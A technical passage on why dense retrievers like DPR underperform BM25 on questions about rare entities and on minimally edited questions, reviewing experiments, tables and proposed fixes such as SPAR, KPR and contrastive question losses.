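The example comes from *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), in which Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built the EntityQuestions data set to test this weakness. They started from Wikidata, a free database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Arve Furset, place of birth, Askvoll). They chose 24 relations and wrote a question template for each, such as "Where was [E] born?", with the subject's name in place of [E]. Every fact came with a Wikipedia sentence that supports it, so the answer should be in the collection. They left out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender, because these would make the scoring unreliable. With up to 1,000 facts per relation, the test has about 22,000 questions.

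The table shows top-20 accuracy in percent for two released versions of DPR and for BM25.

| Questions | DPR, trained on Natural Questions | DPR, trained on four data sets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average of 24 relations | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6 | 48.1 | 89.7 |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
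| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Where is the headquarter of [E]? | 70.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
| Who was [E] created by? | 54.1 | 57.7 | 72.6 |
| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7 | 77.8 | 73.0 |

BM25 beats the DPR model trained on Natural Questions on 21 of the 24 relations, and its lead is especially large for questions about people. Training DPR on more data sets closes less than a third of the average gap.

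Many of DPR's errors involve similar names. When asked where the rock band Mason Proper started, it returned passages on the politician George Mason, the history of Freemasonry and the surname Mason. When asked who created the television series *Veep*, it returned two passages on Beep the Meep, an alien from *Doctor Who*. Other dense retrievers of the time had the same problem. REALM, whose pretraining included filling in hidden names and dates, trailed BM25 by 19.6 points.

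### Why a rare name helps keyword search

BM25 gives rare words more weight, so an obscure surname is a very strong keyword. Suppose that "Furset" occurs in 20 of the 21 million passages and "Arve" in 500, while "where", "was" and "born" each occur in at least 2 million. These counts are invented, but the proportions are plausible. With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 6.0 for "Furset", 4.6 for "Arve", and about 1.0 or less for each of the other three words.

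BM25 gives a passage of average length a score of at least 5.3 if it contains "Arve" and "Furset" once each, using the same settings as in the "sweet love" example. A passage with neither name can't score above about 3, however often it mentions where people were born. BM25 therefore ranks the composer's passages first without any information about who he is. Only 20 passages contain his surname, so nearly all of them could fit in the first 20 results, and one of them probably gives his birthplace.

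BM25's advantage depends on the most important word in the question being rare. In minimally edited questions, the changed word is often a common one, such as "lyrics", and DPR still outperforms BM25.

### Rare entities and unfamiliar question patterns

DPR could fail on these questions because either the names or the question patterns are unfamiliar. The five-word question about Furset, for example, would have been too short to be included in Natural Questions. Sciavolino and colleagues tested each possible cause in a separate experiment, using questions about birthplaces, headquarters and creators.

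An experiment on the effect of names divided entities into eight groups by the number of Wikipedia links pointing to them. DPR did well on the most common entities, but its accuracy fell quickly as entities became rarer. BM25's accuracy depended much less on frequency. DPR also generally did better on entities that appear in its training questions than on randomly chosen entities from the same frequency group.

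This popularity bias helps explain why DPR did much better on the new entities that Liu and colleagues identified in Natural Questions. Those questions came from repeated Google searches, so even entities absent from the training questions were probably fairly well known, unlike most people in Wikidata.

To test the effect of patterns, the researchers fine-tuned DPR (continued its training) on up to 8,000 facts for a single relation. The training and test facts shared no words or word pieces, so DPR couldn't learn the test names. The researchers also trained it with a different wording, such as "What is the birthplace of [E]?" The table gives top-20 accuracy in percent.

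| Retriever | Birthplace | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR before fine-tuning | 25.4 | 70.0 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the test wording | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned on a different wording | 74.7 | 79.9 | 76.2 |
| Only the passage encoder fine-tuned | 72.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| Only the question encoder fine-tuned | 45.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |
| BM25 | 75.3 | 85.0 | 72.6 |

Accuracy on birthplaces nearly tripled, and the different wording worked just as well there. So DPR can retrieve passages about people whose names were not in its training data, provided it was trained on that kind of question. It seems to learn that the name determines which biography is right, and to apply this to new names. Rare names cause the most trouble when DPR has had little training on the kind of question being asked.

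Pretrained knowledge may add to the bias towards well-known entities. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* that dense retrievers favour passages containing answers to which their language model already assigns a high probability.

### Passages that DPR embeds too similarly

The last rows of the table also show that the passage encoder is more at fault than the question encoder. For birthplaces, fine-tuning only the passage encoder gave almost the full improvement, while fine-tuning only the question encoder gave less than half of it. The difference is smaller for creators (78.0% against 73.4%), so poor passage embeddings seem to be a bigger problem for biographies than for passages about books or television series.

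The formula for the score suggests why. For two passages *p*₁ and *p*₂, the difference between their scores is

$$\text{sim}(q,p_1)-\text{sim}(q,p_2)=E_Q(q)^{\top}\big(E_P(p_1)-E_P(p_2)\big)$$

If the two passages have nearly the same embedding, their scores will be close for any question embedding of ordinary length. DPR can still rank the right biography first, but a slight error in the question embedding is enough to reverse the order.

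Sciavolino and colleagues looked for such crowding by plotting passage embeddings in two dimensions. The passages that answer birthplace questions formed a tight cluster before fine-tuning and were more spread out afterwards. The plotting method, t-SNE, tends to keep neighbours together but doesn't preserve distances reliably, so the plot is weaker evidence than the experiment with separate encoders. But both suggest that retraining only the question encoder, which takes less computation, has limited benefits.

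In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) examined what DPR's embeddings leave out. They fed the embeddings through the final layer BERT used to guess hidden words in its original training, which turns a vector into a probability for every word piece in its vocabulary. The most probable words often came from the embedded text. After DPR's training, 53% of the words shared by a question and its correct passage were among the passage embedding's top 20, up from 8% before, so dense retrieval evidently still relies heavily on shared words.

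Parts of rare names are often missing from the words that rank highest for a passage's embedding. A passage on Michael Jack has his name in the title and says that he was born in Folkestone, but "michael" ranked low for its embedding, and DPR failed to find the passage. Ram and colleagues call this "token amnesia". Among questions for which BM25 found a correct passage in its top five, the lowest-ranked word shared by the question and the passage was typically much further down the list when DPR missed the passage. Because this is only a correlation, they also tested the effect of putting the missing words back.

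### Restoring the missing words

Their method needs no further training of DPR. For each word piece *t*, they find a vector *s_t* that BERT's final layer decodes as that piece. They then add a weighted average of these vectors to the embedding *E*(*x*) of a question or passage *x*:

$$E'(x)=E(x)+\lambda\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},\qquad v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{x_i}\,s_{x_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of word pieces in the text, λ controls the strength of the addition, and the weight *w* is larger for rarer pieces, as in BM25. Top-20 accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 49.7% to 65.4%. On the development questions, it rose from 50.4% to 65.2%. When all pieces had equal weight, it reached only 57.7%, so about half of the gain came from emphasising rare pieces.

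The added information was still less precise than a whole name. BM25 fell from 71.4% to 66.2% when it counted BERT's word pieces instead of words, probably because fragments of a rare name also occur in other names.

In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (SPAR), Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021) trained a second dense model to imitate BM25. They used 37 million Wikipedia sentences as queries and ranked passages for each with BM25. The top ten passages served as positives, and five from the bottom of the retrieved list served as negatives. The model has DPR's architecture and uses the same type of loss, but learns which passages share important words with the query.

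SPAR places this model's embeddings next to DPR's, so each text has 1,536 numbers instead of 768. If sim is DPR's score and simᴸ is the imitation model's score, the total is

$$\text{sim}_{\text{SPAR}}(q,p)=\text{sim}(q,p)+\mu\,\text{sim}^{L}(q,p)$$

where μ sets the balance. A single search finds passages that score well on the sum.

On EntityQuestions, DPR trained on four data sets had a top-20 accuracy of 56.6%. SPAR raised this to 73.6%, or 74.0% with PAQ's generated questions in place of Wikipedia sentences. These figures are averages over questions, not relations. BM25 scored 70.8%, and combining it directly with DPR gave 73.3%. SPAR also raised top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions, from 79.5% to 83.0%, so better matching of rare names did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. Only μ was tuned for EntityQuestions, using development questions.

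The imitation model reached 68.4% on its own, within 2.4 points of BM25, so DPR's trouble with rare names probably doesn't come from 768 numbers being too few to represent them. But the model learned little besides keyword matching. Shuffling the words of questions from Natural Questions lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 8 points for DPR. SPAR doubles the size of DPR's index, and training the imitation model took three days on 64 GPUs.

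### Fine-tuning on names and on generated questions

Fine-tuning DPR directly is simpler but can make it less accurate on other questions. When Sciavolino and colleagues fine-tuned it on birthplace questions alone, its top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%, below BM25's 64.4%. Its average accuracy on EntityQuestions rose only from 49.7% to 56.2%, so most of what DPR learned about birthplaces did not help with other relations.

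Including Natural Questions in the fine-tuning brought that score back to 70.8%, but accuracy on birthplaces dropped to 52.0% and the EntityQuestions average to 47.4%. The experiment shows that a narrow addition to the training data can reduce accuracy, but the batch size may explain part of the loss. The researchers had smaller GPUs than DPR's developers and used batches of 24 questions instead of 128.

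DPR did better on EntityQuestions when its training passages were more varied. The researchers trained a new DPR model on 70,000 questions from PAQ, each about a different Wikipedia passage. It scored 59.3%, compared with 45.1% for a model they trained on Natural Questions with the same small batch size. The two training sets are similar in size, so the improvement probably comes from differences in their passages and questions.

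They then kept the PAQ passage encoder fixed and fine-tuned a separate question encoder for each of the 24 relations. Average accuracy rose to 68.4%, still below BM25's 72.0%. A single question encoder for all relations reached 65.4%. Both designs need only one passage index, but separate encoders require the system to recognise the relation before it searches. Errors on questions about people remained the hardest to fix. Accuracy on questions about a person's children was 63.0%, against 85.0% for BM25.

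### Giving the retriever a vector for each entity

*Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) presents KPR, a retriever that takes information about entities from a table outside its encoder. The table holds vectors for 7.2 million Wikipedia entities. To make each vector, the researchers collect up to 128 passages that link to the entity, hide its name, and average the vectors that BERT produces at the hidden position. Each vector therefore reflects the contexts in which the entity occurs.

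When KPR embeds a text, it looks up the names in a dictionary and retrieves the vectors of the possible entities. An additional layer compares these vectors with BERT's embedding of the text, gives each one a weight, and adds the weighted vectors to the embedding. For an ambiguous name such as "Apple", the dictionary lists both the company and the fruit, and the layer can use the rest of the text to weight them. Adding a new entity requires a vector and a dictionary entry, but no retraining.

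KPR raised top-20 accuracy on EntityQuestions from 56.8% to 69.4% and on Natural Questions from 79.3% to 80.7%. It did about as well as BM25 on rare entities and much better on common ones.

Some of this gain doesn't depend on knowledge about the entities. KPR still reached 64.9% on EntityQuestions with random vectors in the table. A random vector can mark a question and a passage as both being about Arve Furset, even though it holds no facts about him. By this comparison, more than half of the improvement comes from having a consistent label for each name, and the rest comes from the information in the vectors.

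Changing the pretraining helped even more than adding KPR's entity layer. When Yamada and colleagues replaced BERT with RetroMAE, a BERT-based model with pretraining designed for retrieval, ordinary DPR's score rose from 56.8% to 70.9%. Adding the entity layer raised it to 74.7%.

### Where recent retrievers stand

Average scores suggest that newer dense retrievers have nearly solved the problem. In the same tests, three widely used models about the size of DPR scored close to BM25 (71.2%) on EntityQuestions, with gte-base at 70.8%, bge-base at 71.0% and e5-base at 72.4%. KPR built on bge-base reached 76.8%.

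The averages don't show a remaining weakness on rare names. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides EntityQuestions by entity frequency and measures top-20 accuracy in each group. In the table, NV-Embed is a newer retriever built from a large language model, and RPDR is the paper's own retriever.

| Retriever | Frequency 10–100 | 100–10,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
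| Contriever | 53.3 | 61.0 | 67.6 |
| NV-Embed | 61.6 | 70.7 | 84.3 |
| RPDR | 68.1 | 71.2 | 70.0 |

NV-Embed is 15 points ahead of BM25 on the most common entities but 2 points behind on the rarest, so popularity bias persists in a much stronger retriever, although the deficit on rare names is now small. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) reports a similar split on another test, where BM25 did better than dense retrievers on queries about entities but far worse on abstract ones. Even models with 7 or 8 billion parameters missed details that were plainly in the passages.

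Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, found that some entities were hard for all eight dense retrievers they studied to retrieve, and that a simple model could partly predict which entities these were from the entities' embeddings. Each query described a related entity. For a particular church, for example, the query described Romanesque architecture. The test therefore measures whether a retriever associates the related entity with the target, not whether it can match a rare name.

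RPDR's result on the rarest entities shows that training can overcome the disadvantage of an unfamiliar name. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained Contriever on generated questions about obscure subjects, keeping only the questions whose text another model could reconstruct from the embedding. For a question about the birthplace of Pope John XIX, Contriever's first passage was about John X of Antioch before this training and about the right pope afterwards. The training also included EntityQuestions' own training set, so the model was trained on the same question patterns. Choosing the generated questions at random worked almost as well, at 67.7%.

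Names with unusual spellings, such as "Ern Noskó", remained difficult and accounted for 72% of the failures the researchers examined by hand. They therefore trained a classifier to send each question to either RPDR or BM25, which raised accuracy on the rarest entities from 68.1% to 72.2%.

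## Why DPR gives near-identical questions the same passages

DPR ranks passages by score alone. If an edited question retrieves the same passages as the original, the edit has moved the question's embedding too little or in the wrong direction. How far the embedding has to move depends on the passages' scores for the original question.

### When an edit changes the ranking

Let *p* be the passage that answers the original question *q*, and *p′* the passage that answers the edited question *q′*. To keep the formulas short, *p* and *p′* also stand for the passages' embeddings. The margin *m* is the lead that *p* has over *p′* for the original question, and the shift *d* is the difference between the two questions' embeddings:

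$$m=\text{sim}(q,p)-\text{sim}(q,p'),\qquad d=E_Q(q')-E_Q(q)$$

Since the edited question has the embedding *E_Q*(*q*) + *d*, the lead of *p′* over *p* for that question is

$$\text{sim}(q',p')-\text{sim}(q',p)=\big(E_Q(q)+d\big)^{\top}(p'-p)=d^{\top}(p'-p)-m$$

DPR therefore ranks *p′* above *p* for the edited question only if

$$d^{\top}(p'-p)>m$$

Suppose the original question has the embedding (3, 0) and the passages are *p* = (2, 0) and *p′* = (1, 1). Their scores for the original question are 6 and 3, so *m* is 3. The difference *p′* − *p* is (−1, 1). The table shows what four shifts would do.

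| Shift *d* | Edited question | *d*ᵀ(*p′* − *p*) | Score of *p* | Score of *p′* | Right passage ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 | 6 | 4 | no |
| (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 4 | 6 | 7 | yes |
| (4, 0) | (7, 0) | −4 | 14 | 7 | no |
| (−2, 2) | (1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 3 | yes |

The first shift is in a useful direction but is too small to correct the error. The third is as long as the second and makes the error worse. The fourth is shorter than either but corrects the error because it points exactly along the difference between the passage vectors. In that direction, any shift longer than *m* / ‖*p′* − *p*‖, or about 2.1, is enough. No shorter shift in any direction can correct the error.

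The badly placed anthem question from the earlier example fails in the same way. For the lyrics question, the passage on Key scores 11 and the passage on Smith scores 10, so *m* is 1. The encoder shifted the music question by (0, 0.4, −0.4), which changes the gap between the two scores by only 0.8, so the passage on Key still ranks first.

To rank first in the full collection, *p′* has to outscore every passage above it, including any others on the original answer, but it can enter the top 20 by outscoring only some of them. This fits DPR's results on the GPT set, where top-1 accuracy fell by 15 points and top-20 accuracy by only 8.

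### How training changes the margin and the shift

DPR's loss for a question falls as the positive passage's score rises further above the negatives' scores. If *p′* is the only negative for *q*, the loss is log(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), where the margin *m* is the positive passage's score minus the score of *p′*. At a margin of 3 the loss is only about 0.05, but a larger margin still lowers it. The triplet loss that Karpukhin and colleagues also tried reaches zero at a margin of 1, so larger margins don't lower it further.

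The passage that answers an edited question is likely to be a BM25 hard negative for the original question, because it probably shares most of the original question's words and may not contain its answer.

Each training step on such a pair moves *p* along the question's embedding and *p′* the opposite way, which improves the result for the original question but makes an edit harder to detect. In the example, an exaggerated step of half a unit would put *p* at (2.5, 0) and *p′* at (0.5, 1), doubling the margin from 3 to 6. The shift of (0, 4) still contributes only 4, which was enough to overcome the old margin but not the new one, so the edited question now gets the wrong passage.

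This step doesn't use the edited question, so nothing in the step enlarges *d*. Training also moves the original question's embedding away from *p′* and towards *p*. If the encoder treats the two questions almost alike, the edited question's embedding moves the same way.

A direct correction requires training to compare *p′* with *p* for the edited question. This can happen if *q′* is itself a training question and BM25 selects *p* as its hard negative. Otherwise, the two questions have to be in the same batch, where each one's positive passage becomes a negative for the other. If *m′* is the lead of *p′* over *p* for the edited question, the equation above gives

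$$m+m'=d^{\top}(p'-p)$$

Both questions can have a large lead only if the right-hand side is large, so training them in the same batch pushes their embeddings apart. With the shift of (0, 1), *m* is 3 and *m′* is −2. Counting only these two passages, the loss is 0.05 for the original question and 2.13 for the edited one, so almost all of the correction comes from the edited question.

### How often two similar questions share a batch

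With 58,880 training questions in batches of 128, two particular questions share a batch about once in 460 passes. Over DPR's 40 passes, the probability that they meet at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{127}{58{,}879}\right)^{40}\approx 0.083$$

About 8% of pairs of training questions share a batch at least once during training, and only about 0.35% do so more than once. By contrast, a question that keeps the same BM25 negative throughout training is compared with that passage 40 times.

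The model that Zhang and colleagues tested used batches of 64, which lowers the chance that two particular questions share a batch to about 4%. Their version built on BERT-large used batches of 32, which lowers it to about 2%. This could be one reason the larger model did slightly worse on edited questions.

Even these figures overstate DPR's performance on most of the edited questions in the test, because they apply only when the original and edited questions are both in the training set. If only the original is there, DPR has to learn from other questions that the edited word matters.

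This account of the margin and the batches is inferred from the formulas and treats embeddings as if they could move independently, but all questions share the encoder's weights. If training on a few questions about music and lyrics makes the encoder separate those words, it may also separate them in questions that never shared a batch. Training can therefore enlarge *d* indirectly. It must do so to some extent, since DPR finds the new answer within its first five passages for 57% of the GPT set. However, some of those passages answer both questions, so DPR can find them without changing the ranking.

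Fine-tuning DPR on birthplace questions nearly tripled its accuracy on them. This fits the argument, because the questions in each batch differed only slightly from one another and each had its own passage. But the fine-tuning also trained DPR on far more birthplace questions than before, so the composition of the batches may explain only part of the gain.

### The explanation from Zhang and colleagues

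Zhang and colleagues argue that DPR gives an edited question an embedding "overly similar" to the original's because its loss never compares questions with one another.

The ranking condition supports this account but also allows two other causes. The shift may be long enough but point in the wrong direction, or the margin may be too large for any reasonable shift to overcome. We can't tell from the 70% overlap between the retrieved passages which of these causes is responsible. A shift in the wrong direction could even reduce the overlap without ranking the right passage higher, which may be why the retrained version with the least overlap did not retrieve best.

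DPR ranks passages very well for its training questions, which suggests that its margins on them are large. If large margins contribute to the problem, editing unseen questions should cause fewer errors than editing training questions, provided the edits are equally difficult. Zhang and colleagues edited only training questions, so their results can't be used to test this prediction.

Whatever the cause, a remedy has to enlarge the shift for edits that change the answer while keeping it small for rewordings.

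### The passage encoder's contribution

The question encoder produces the shift, but the passage encoder produces the difference *p′* − *p*. If the passages on Key and Smith differ mainly in, say, the countries and dates they mention, even a question encoder that separates "lyrics" from "music" perfectly may not change which passage ranks higher.

In *An Encoder Attribution Analysis for Dense Passage Retriever in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Li, Ma and Lin (2022) measured how much each encoder matters by exchanging encoders between models. They trained DPR separately on each of the five data sets from its original tests. To assess one model's question encoder, they paired it with passage encoders from the different models and averaged the top-20 accuracy. They did the reverse for the passage encoder.

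On all five data sets, accuracy held up better with the original passage encoder and a different question encoder than with the reverse. On CuratedTREC, using question encoders from other data sets improved average accuracy. This is plausible because CuratedTREC's training set is very small, and the models trained on Natural Questions and TriviaQA beat the model trained on CuratedTREC there.

Li and colleagues suggest that the passage encoder matters more because it has to represent 21 million passages, far more than the number of questions. When they trained models on different amounts of data, the passage encoder seemed to depend mainly on how much of Wikipedia the training passages covered and how much they overlapped with the passages needed for the test. The question encoder depended more on the complexity of the training examples.

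These results are for ordinary test questions, so they don't show which encoder causes more errors on slightly edited questions. An encoder that matters a great deal for finding the right topic may not be the one that fails to distinguish "start" from "stop". But in the experiments on rare names, fine-tuning only the passage encoder gave almost the full gain for birthplaces. Taken together, the two sets of results make it risky to assume that the question encoder is the only problem.

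### What DPR's training adds to BERT

DPR's errors could also come from BERT. If BERT never learned the fact that distinguishes two passages, training DPR on questions and passages might not add it.

*Dense Passage Retrieval: Is it Retrieving?* (Reichman and Heck, 2024) tested this with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers while the network stays unchanged. If the probe succeeds, those numbers must contain the information it needs. Here the probe had to pick the correct passage for a question from a set that also held one to four hard negatives, using the network's numbers for the question and each passage. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in percent, on the last layer of BERT before and after DPR's training.

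| Passages to choose from | Chance | BERT | After DPR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 84 | 82 |
| 3 | 33 | 73 | 71 |
| 4 | 25 | 66 | 63 |
| 5 | 20 | 61 | 56 |

The probe did slightly better on BERT than on DPR in every comparison. Reichman and Heck conclude that BERT can already distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and that DPR's training mainly changes how the model accesses the information it stores.

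They also estimated how much individual neurons contribute to the output. After DPR's training, many more neurons were strongly active. For the question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, the number rose from 100 to 533. They interpret this as more routes to the same stored knowledge, which would let differently worded questions reach it.

In a third experiment, Reichman and Heck removed facts from BERT before training it as a retriever. They took 284 questions that both DPR and the probe on BERT had answered correctly, and used three editing methods to overwrite the relevant facts with false ones. Depending on the method, 81% to 100% of the facts they successfully removed were still missing after DPR's training. They infer that the knowledge in the original language model limits what the retriever can find.

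Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, repeated the first two experiments but not the third. Their probes were 10 to 15 points less accurate, perhaps because the original paper left out details of its data and classifier. They again found no advantage for DPR over BERT on either Natural Questions or MS MARCO. Unlike Reichman and Heck, they found that the passage encoder often did worse than the question encoder. They suggest that the passage encoder loses details when it compresses longer texts.

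The pattern did not hold for all retrievers. Contriever, which averages the vectors of all the words in a text, had probe accuracy close to that of BERT with the same averaging. For RepLlama, a retriever built from the language model Llama, fine-tuning improved accuracy in the deeper layers by 18 to 22%. The number of active neurons rose in DPR's question encoder but fell in Contriever and RepLlama. Yao and colleagues warn that the method used to estimate a neuron's contribution may be unreliable for dense retrievers.

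The probe itself has a more serious weakness. In the version that Yao and colleagues describe, the classifier places the vectors for the question and all the passages side by side and computes weighted sums of the numbers. With two passages, its preference for the one listed first has the form

$$f=a^{\top}q+b^{\top}p_1+c^{\top}p_2+e$$

where *q*, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the three vectors and training sets *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*. No term multiplies the question by a passage, so the classifier can't check whether the two match.

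No choice of weights makes *f* right on both anthem questions whichever passage is listed first. It would have to be positive for the lyrics question with Key first and for the music question with Smith first, and negative for the lyrics question with Smith first and for the music question with Key first. But the two values that must be positive have the same sum as the two that must be negative, because each pair contains the same terms.

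Such a probe can still beat chance by learning what annotated passages generally look like. For instance, they may come from the opening of an article more often than BM25's negatives do. If Reichman and Heck used the same kind of classifier, their results are weak evidence about whether BERT can match a passage to a question. The fact-removal experiment would then have the same problem, because it uses the probe to determine which facts are gone.

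There is also evidence against a strict limit. BERT is unlikely to store the birthplaces of most of the obscure people in the birthplace questions, yet fine-tuning made DPR about as accurate as BM25 on those questions. A retriever can find a passage containing a fact it doesn't store if it can match the name and the kind of information requested.

The retrieved passages in Reichman and Heck's examples are more informative about small edits. In these examples, training had taught DPR to find a question's topic much more consistently than the particular fact it asked for. For "what type of government does kenya have 2018", untrained BERT's first passage was about Kenya's government and contained the answer. Its other passages came from articles on a Nigerian party, a Kenyan crisis and the Kingdom of Kongo, among others. DPR returned four passages from "Government of Kenya" and one from "Politics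 of Kenya", but the first one lacked the answer. For a question about where a Robinson projection distorts the map most, all five of DPR's passages came from articles on the projection or its inventor, but the first one again lacked the answer.

### A preference for the expected answer

Associations that BERT learned in pretraining can also cause DPR to retrieve the wrong passages. When a question is about a person's citizenship, a language model may already favour one country as the answer, and the retriever may then give higher scores to passages that name that country. Avigad and colleagues call this search-by-answer bias and tested for it with pairs of short artificial passages.

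The tests were built from a database of facts. For the question "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?", the recorded answer is India, and the alternative, Bulgaria, comes from the answers to other citizenship questions. The first test compares two passages that differ only in the country. In the second, the recorded answer appears in a sentence about something else, so a retriever that selects passages by what the question asks should always prefer the other passage. The table gives the results for DPR.

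| Test | Passage with expected answer | Other passage | DPR prefers expected answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different answer | Mukul Roy has citizenship in India. | Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria. | 62.5% | 0.21 |
| Wrong relation | Mukul Roy died in India. | Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria. | 36.6% | 0.19 |

To measure the model's expectation, Avigad and colleagues gave it a sentence with the country hidden, such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of …". They used the layer with which BERT originally predicted hidden words to find the probability of each country. The strength of the expectation is

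$$x=\log P(\text{India})-\log P(\text{Bulgaria})$$

They kept only facts for which *x* was positive and both answers were each one word piece long, then drew 1,000 at random. The last column of the table gives the correlation between *x* and the retriever's preference for the passage with the expected answer.

The correlations are positive but weak. Differences in *x* account for about 4% of the variation in DPR's preferences in each test. When the facts in the second test are ranked by expectation, DPR chose the passage with the wrong relation for 32% of those in the lower half and 41% of those in the upper half. The other seven retrievers also had positive correlations in both tests, and DPR's correlation was the lowest of the eight in the first test.

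The bias seems to predate DPR's training. When Avigad and colleagues measured expectations with the original BERT instead of the trained retriever, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.22 and 0.19.

The average is 36.6%, but the rate varies widely between types of fact. DPR preferred the wrong relation in 100% of the pairs about manufacturers, 6% of those about birthplaces and 1% of those about native languages. Some of this variation must come from the artificial sentences. For a manufacturer, the wrong sentence might say that the company owns the product, and owning a product is much closer in meaning to making it than a place of death is to citizenship. The selection of facts also favours cases where the model has an expectation, so these percentages aren't error rates for ordinary searches.

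If BERT predicts the same answer before and after a question is edited, DPR's bias toward passages with that answer could make it less sensitive to the edit. Passages with the original answer would then also score too high for the edited question. Avigad and colleagues changed the passages and kept the question fixed, so their tests don't measure this directly. Because the correlations are weak, this bias is more likely to contribute to DPR's errors on edited questions than to be their main cause.

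### What a single vector can and cannot do

A fault caused by training differs from a limit that no training could overcome. Weller and colleagues present a theorem that gives the minimum embedding size needed to return every possible set of passages, and they built a data set called LIMIT to show such a limit in practice.

LIMIT consists of 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two people do. All the correct answers come from the same 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every pair of them. The task is trivial for a human reader, and BM25 gets almost everything right. Weller and colleagues tested embedding models with up to 4,096 numbers per vector, and the models found fewer than 20% of the relevant descriptions in their first 100 results.

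BM25's success depends on exact wording. In a version with only the 46 relevant descriptions, replacing the words for the things people like with synonyms lowered BM25's score by more than 89% and a Qwen3 embedding model's score by 39%.

But LIMIT's difficulty doesn't come mainly from the size of the vectors. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without an encoder, 12 dimensions were enough for the version with 46 descriptions, yet real models with far more dimensions failed on it. On the full data set, fine-tuning an encoder on similar questions raised the share of relevant descriptions in its first ten results from almost zero to only 2.8%.

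*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* separates the two explanations by keeping the document embeddings fixed and calculating the best possible vector for each question. The vector's inner product with *p* − *n* must be positive for every relevant document *p* and every irrelevant document *n*, which is the same form as the condition for an edited question. Across 20 data sets, including LIMIT, these vectors could retrieve more than 95% of the relevant documents in nearly every case. The question encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often retrieved less than 25%.

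This calculation uses the correct answers to choose the vector, so it shows only that a good vector exists. If a question has a single relevant passage and all embeddings have length 1, the passage's own embedding always works as the question vector, because it scores 1 with itself and less with every other passage. DPR doesn't fix the lengths, so this guarantee doesn't strictly hold for it, but the difficulty is clearly in turning the question's words into the right vector.

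Fine-tuned encoders did that well only for questions they had seen in training. On BRIGHT, a set of complex questions that require reasoning, a small BERT-type model with 768-number embeddings found 96% of the relevant documents for its training questions but only 15% for new ones. On LIMIT, a model with 2,560-number embeddings learned the training questions perfectly but found only 7% of the relevant descriptions for new questions, even though all of those descriptions had appeared in training. According to the paper, a different training setup might narrow the gap.

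The number of dimensions matters even less for small edits. One passage must rank first before the edit and another after it, and the example at the start of this section does that with two numbers per embedding. For whole collections, Bangachev and colleagues cite an older result that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough, however large the collection, if each question has *k* relevant passages and the gap may be arbitrarily small. With one relevant passage per question, that is three dimensions. Such tiny gaps would be useless in practice because the slightest error would change the ranking, but the result shows that the number of dimensions sets a limit only in combination with the required gap.

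Adding dimensions to the embeddings also does not by itself enlarge the shift between two questions. This is consistent with the finding that BERT-large, which produces 1,024 numbers per embedding, did not improve retrieval on edited questions.

An encoder that separates near-identical questions might still be hard to learn. The proof in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* uses an artificial task in which changing one word of a question can completely change the right documents, as if "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" had nothing in common. A small network could represent the correct encoder, but a learner that uses only averages over the training data would need exponentially many averages to find it. The same task is easier for a learner that can examine individual examples and solve equations. Real edits are also far more regular, since replacing "music"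 with "lyrics" has much the same effect across questions about songs. An encoder could learn that effect from examples that contrast the two words, but DPR's training rarely includes them.

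## Retraining DPR to tell similar questions apart, and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct DPR's errors by adding contrasting examples to its training. For each training question, they looked for one question with the same meaning and another that differs by a few words and has a different answer. They also added a second loss that compares the questions with one another.

### Making the extra questions

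The questions with the same meaning come from back-translation, in which software translates the original into another language and back into English, usually changing some of the wording. For example, "Who wrote the music for the national anthem?" might become "Who composed the music of the national anthem?" Zhang and colleagues used translation models for six languages and discarded results that were identical to the original or that a paraphrase-recognition model rejected.

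The edited questions come from PAQ, the collection of questions generated from Wikipedia. The researchers used PAQ's own retriever to find questions similar to each training question, then applied the same filters they had used to build the test. They trained DPR with 33,000 of the remaining questions. Using the same filters makes the training examples closely resemble the test questions, which favours the method.

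PAQ also records the passage each question was generated from, so DPR's ordinary loss can include the edited questions, with that passage as the positive and BM25 results as the negatives. The paraphrases are used only in the new loss. Each epoch, the program randomly selects a new paraphrase, edited question and negative passage for each training question, which limits overfitting.

### A loss on pairs of questions

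The new loss uses the inner product of two question embeddings, sim(*q*₁, *q*₂) = *E_Q*(*q*₁)ᵀ*E_Q*(*q*₂). Let *q*⁺ be a paraphrase of the training question *q*, and *q*⁻ an edited version with a different answer. Zhang and colleagues tried three forms. The first, InfoNCE, has the same form as DPR's ordinary loss, with questions in place of passages:

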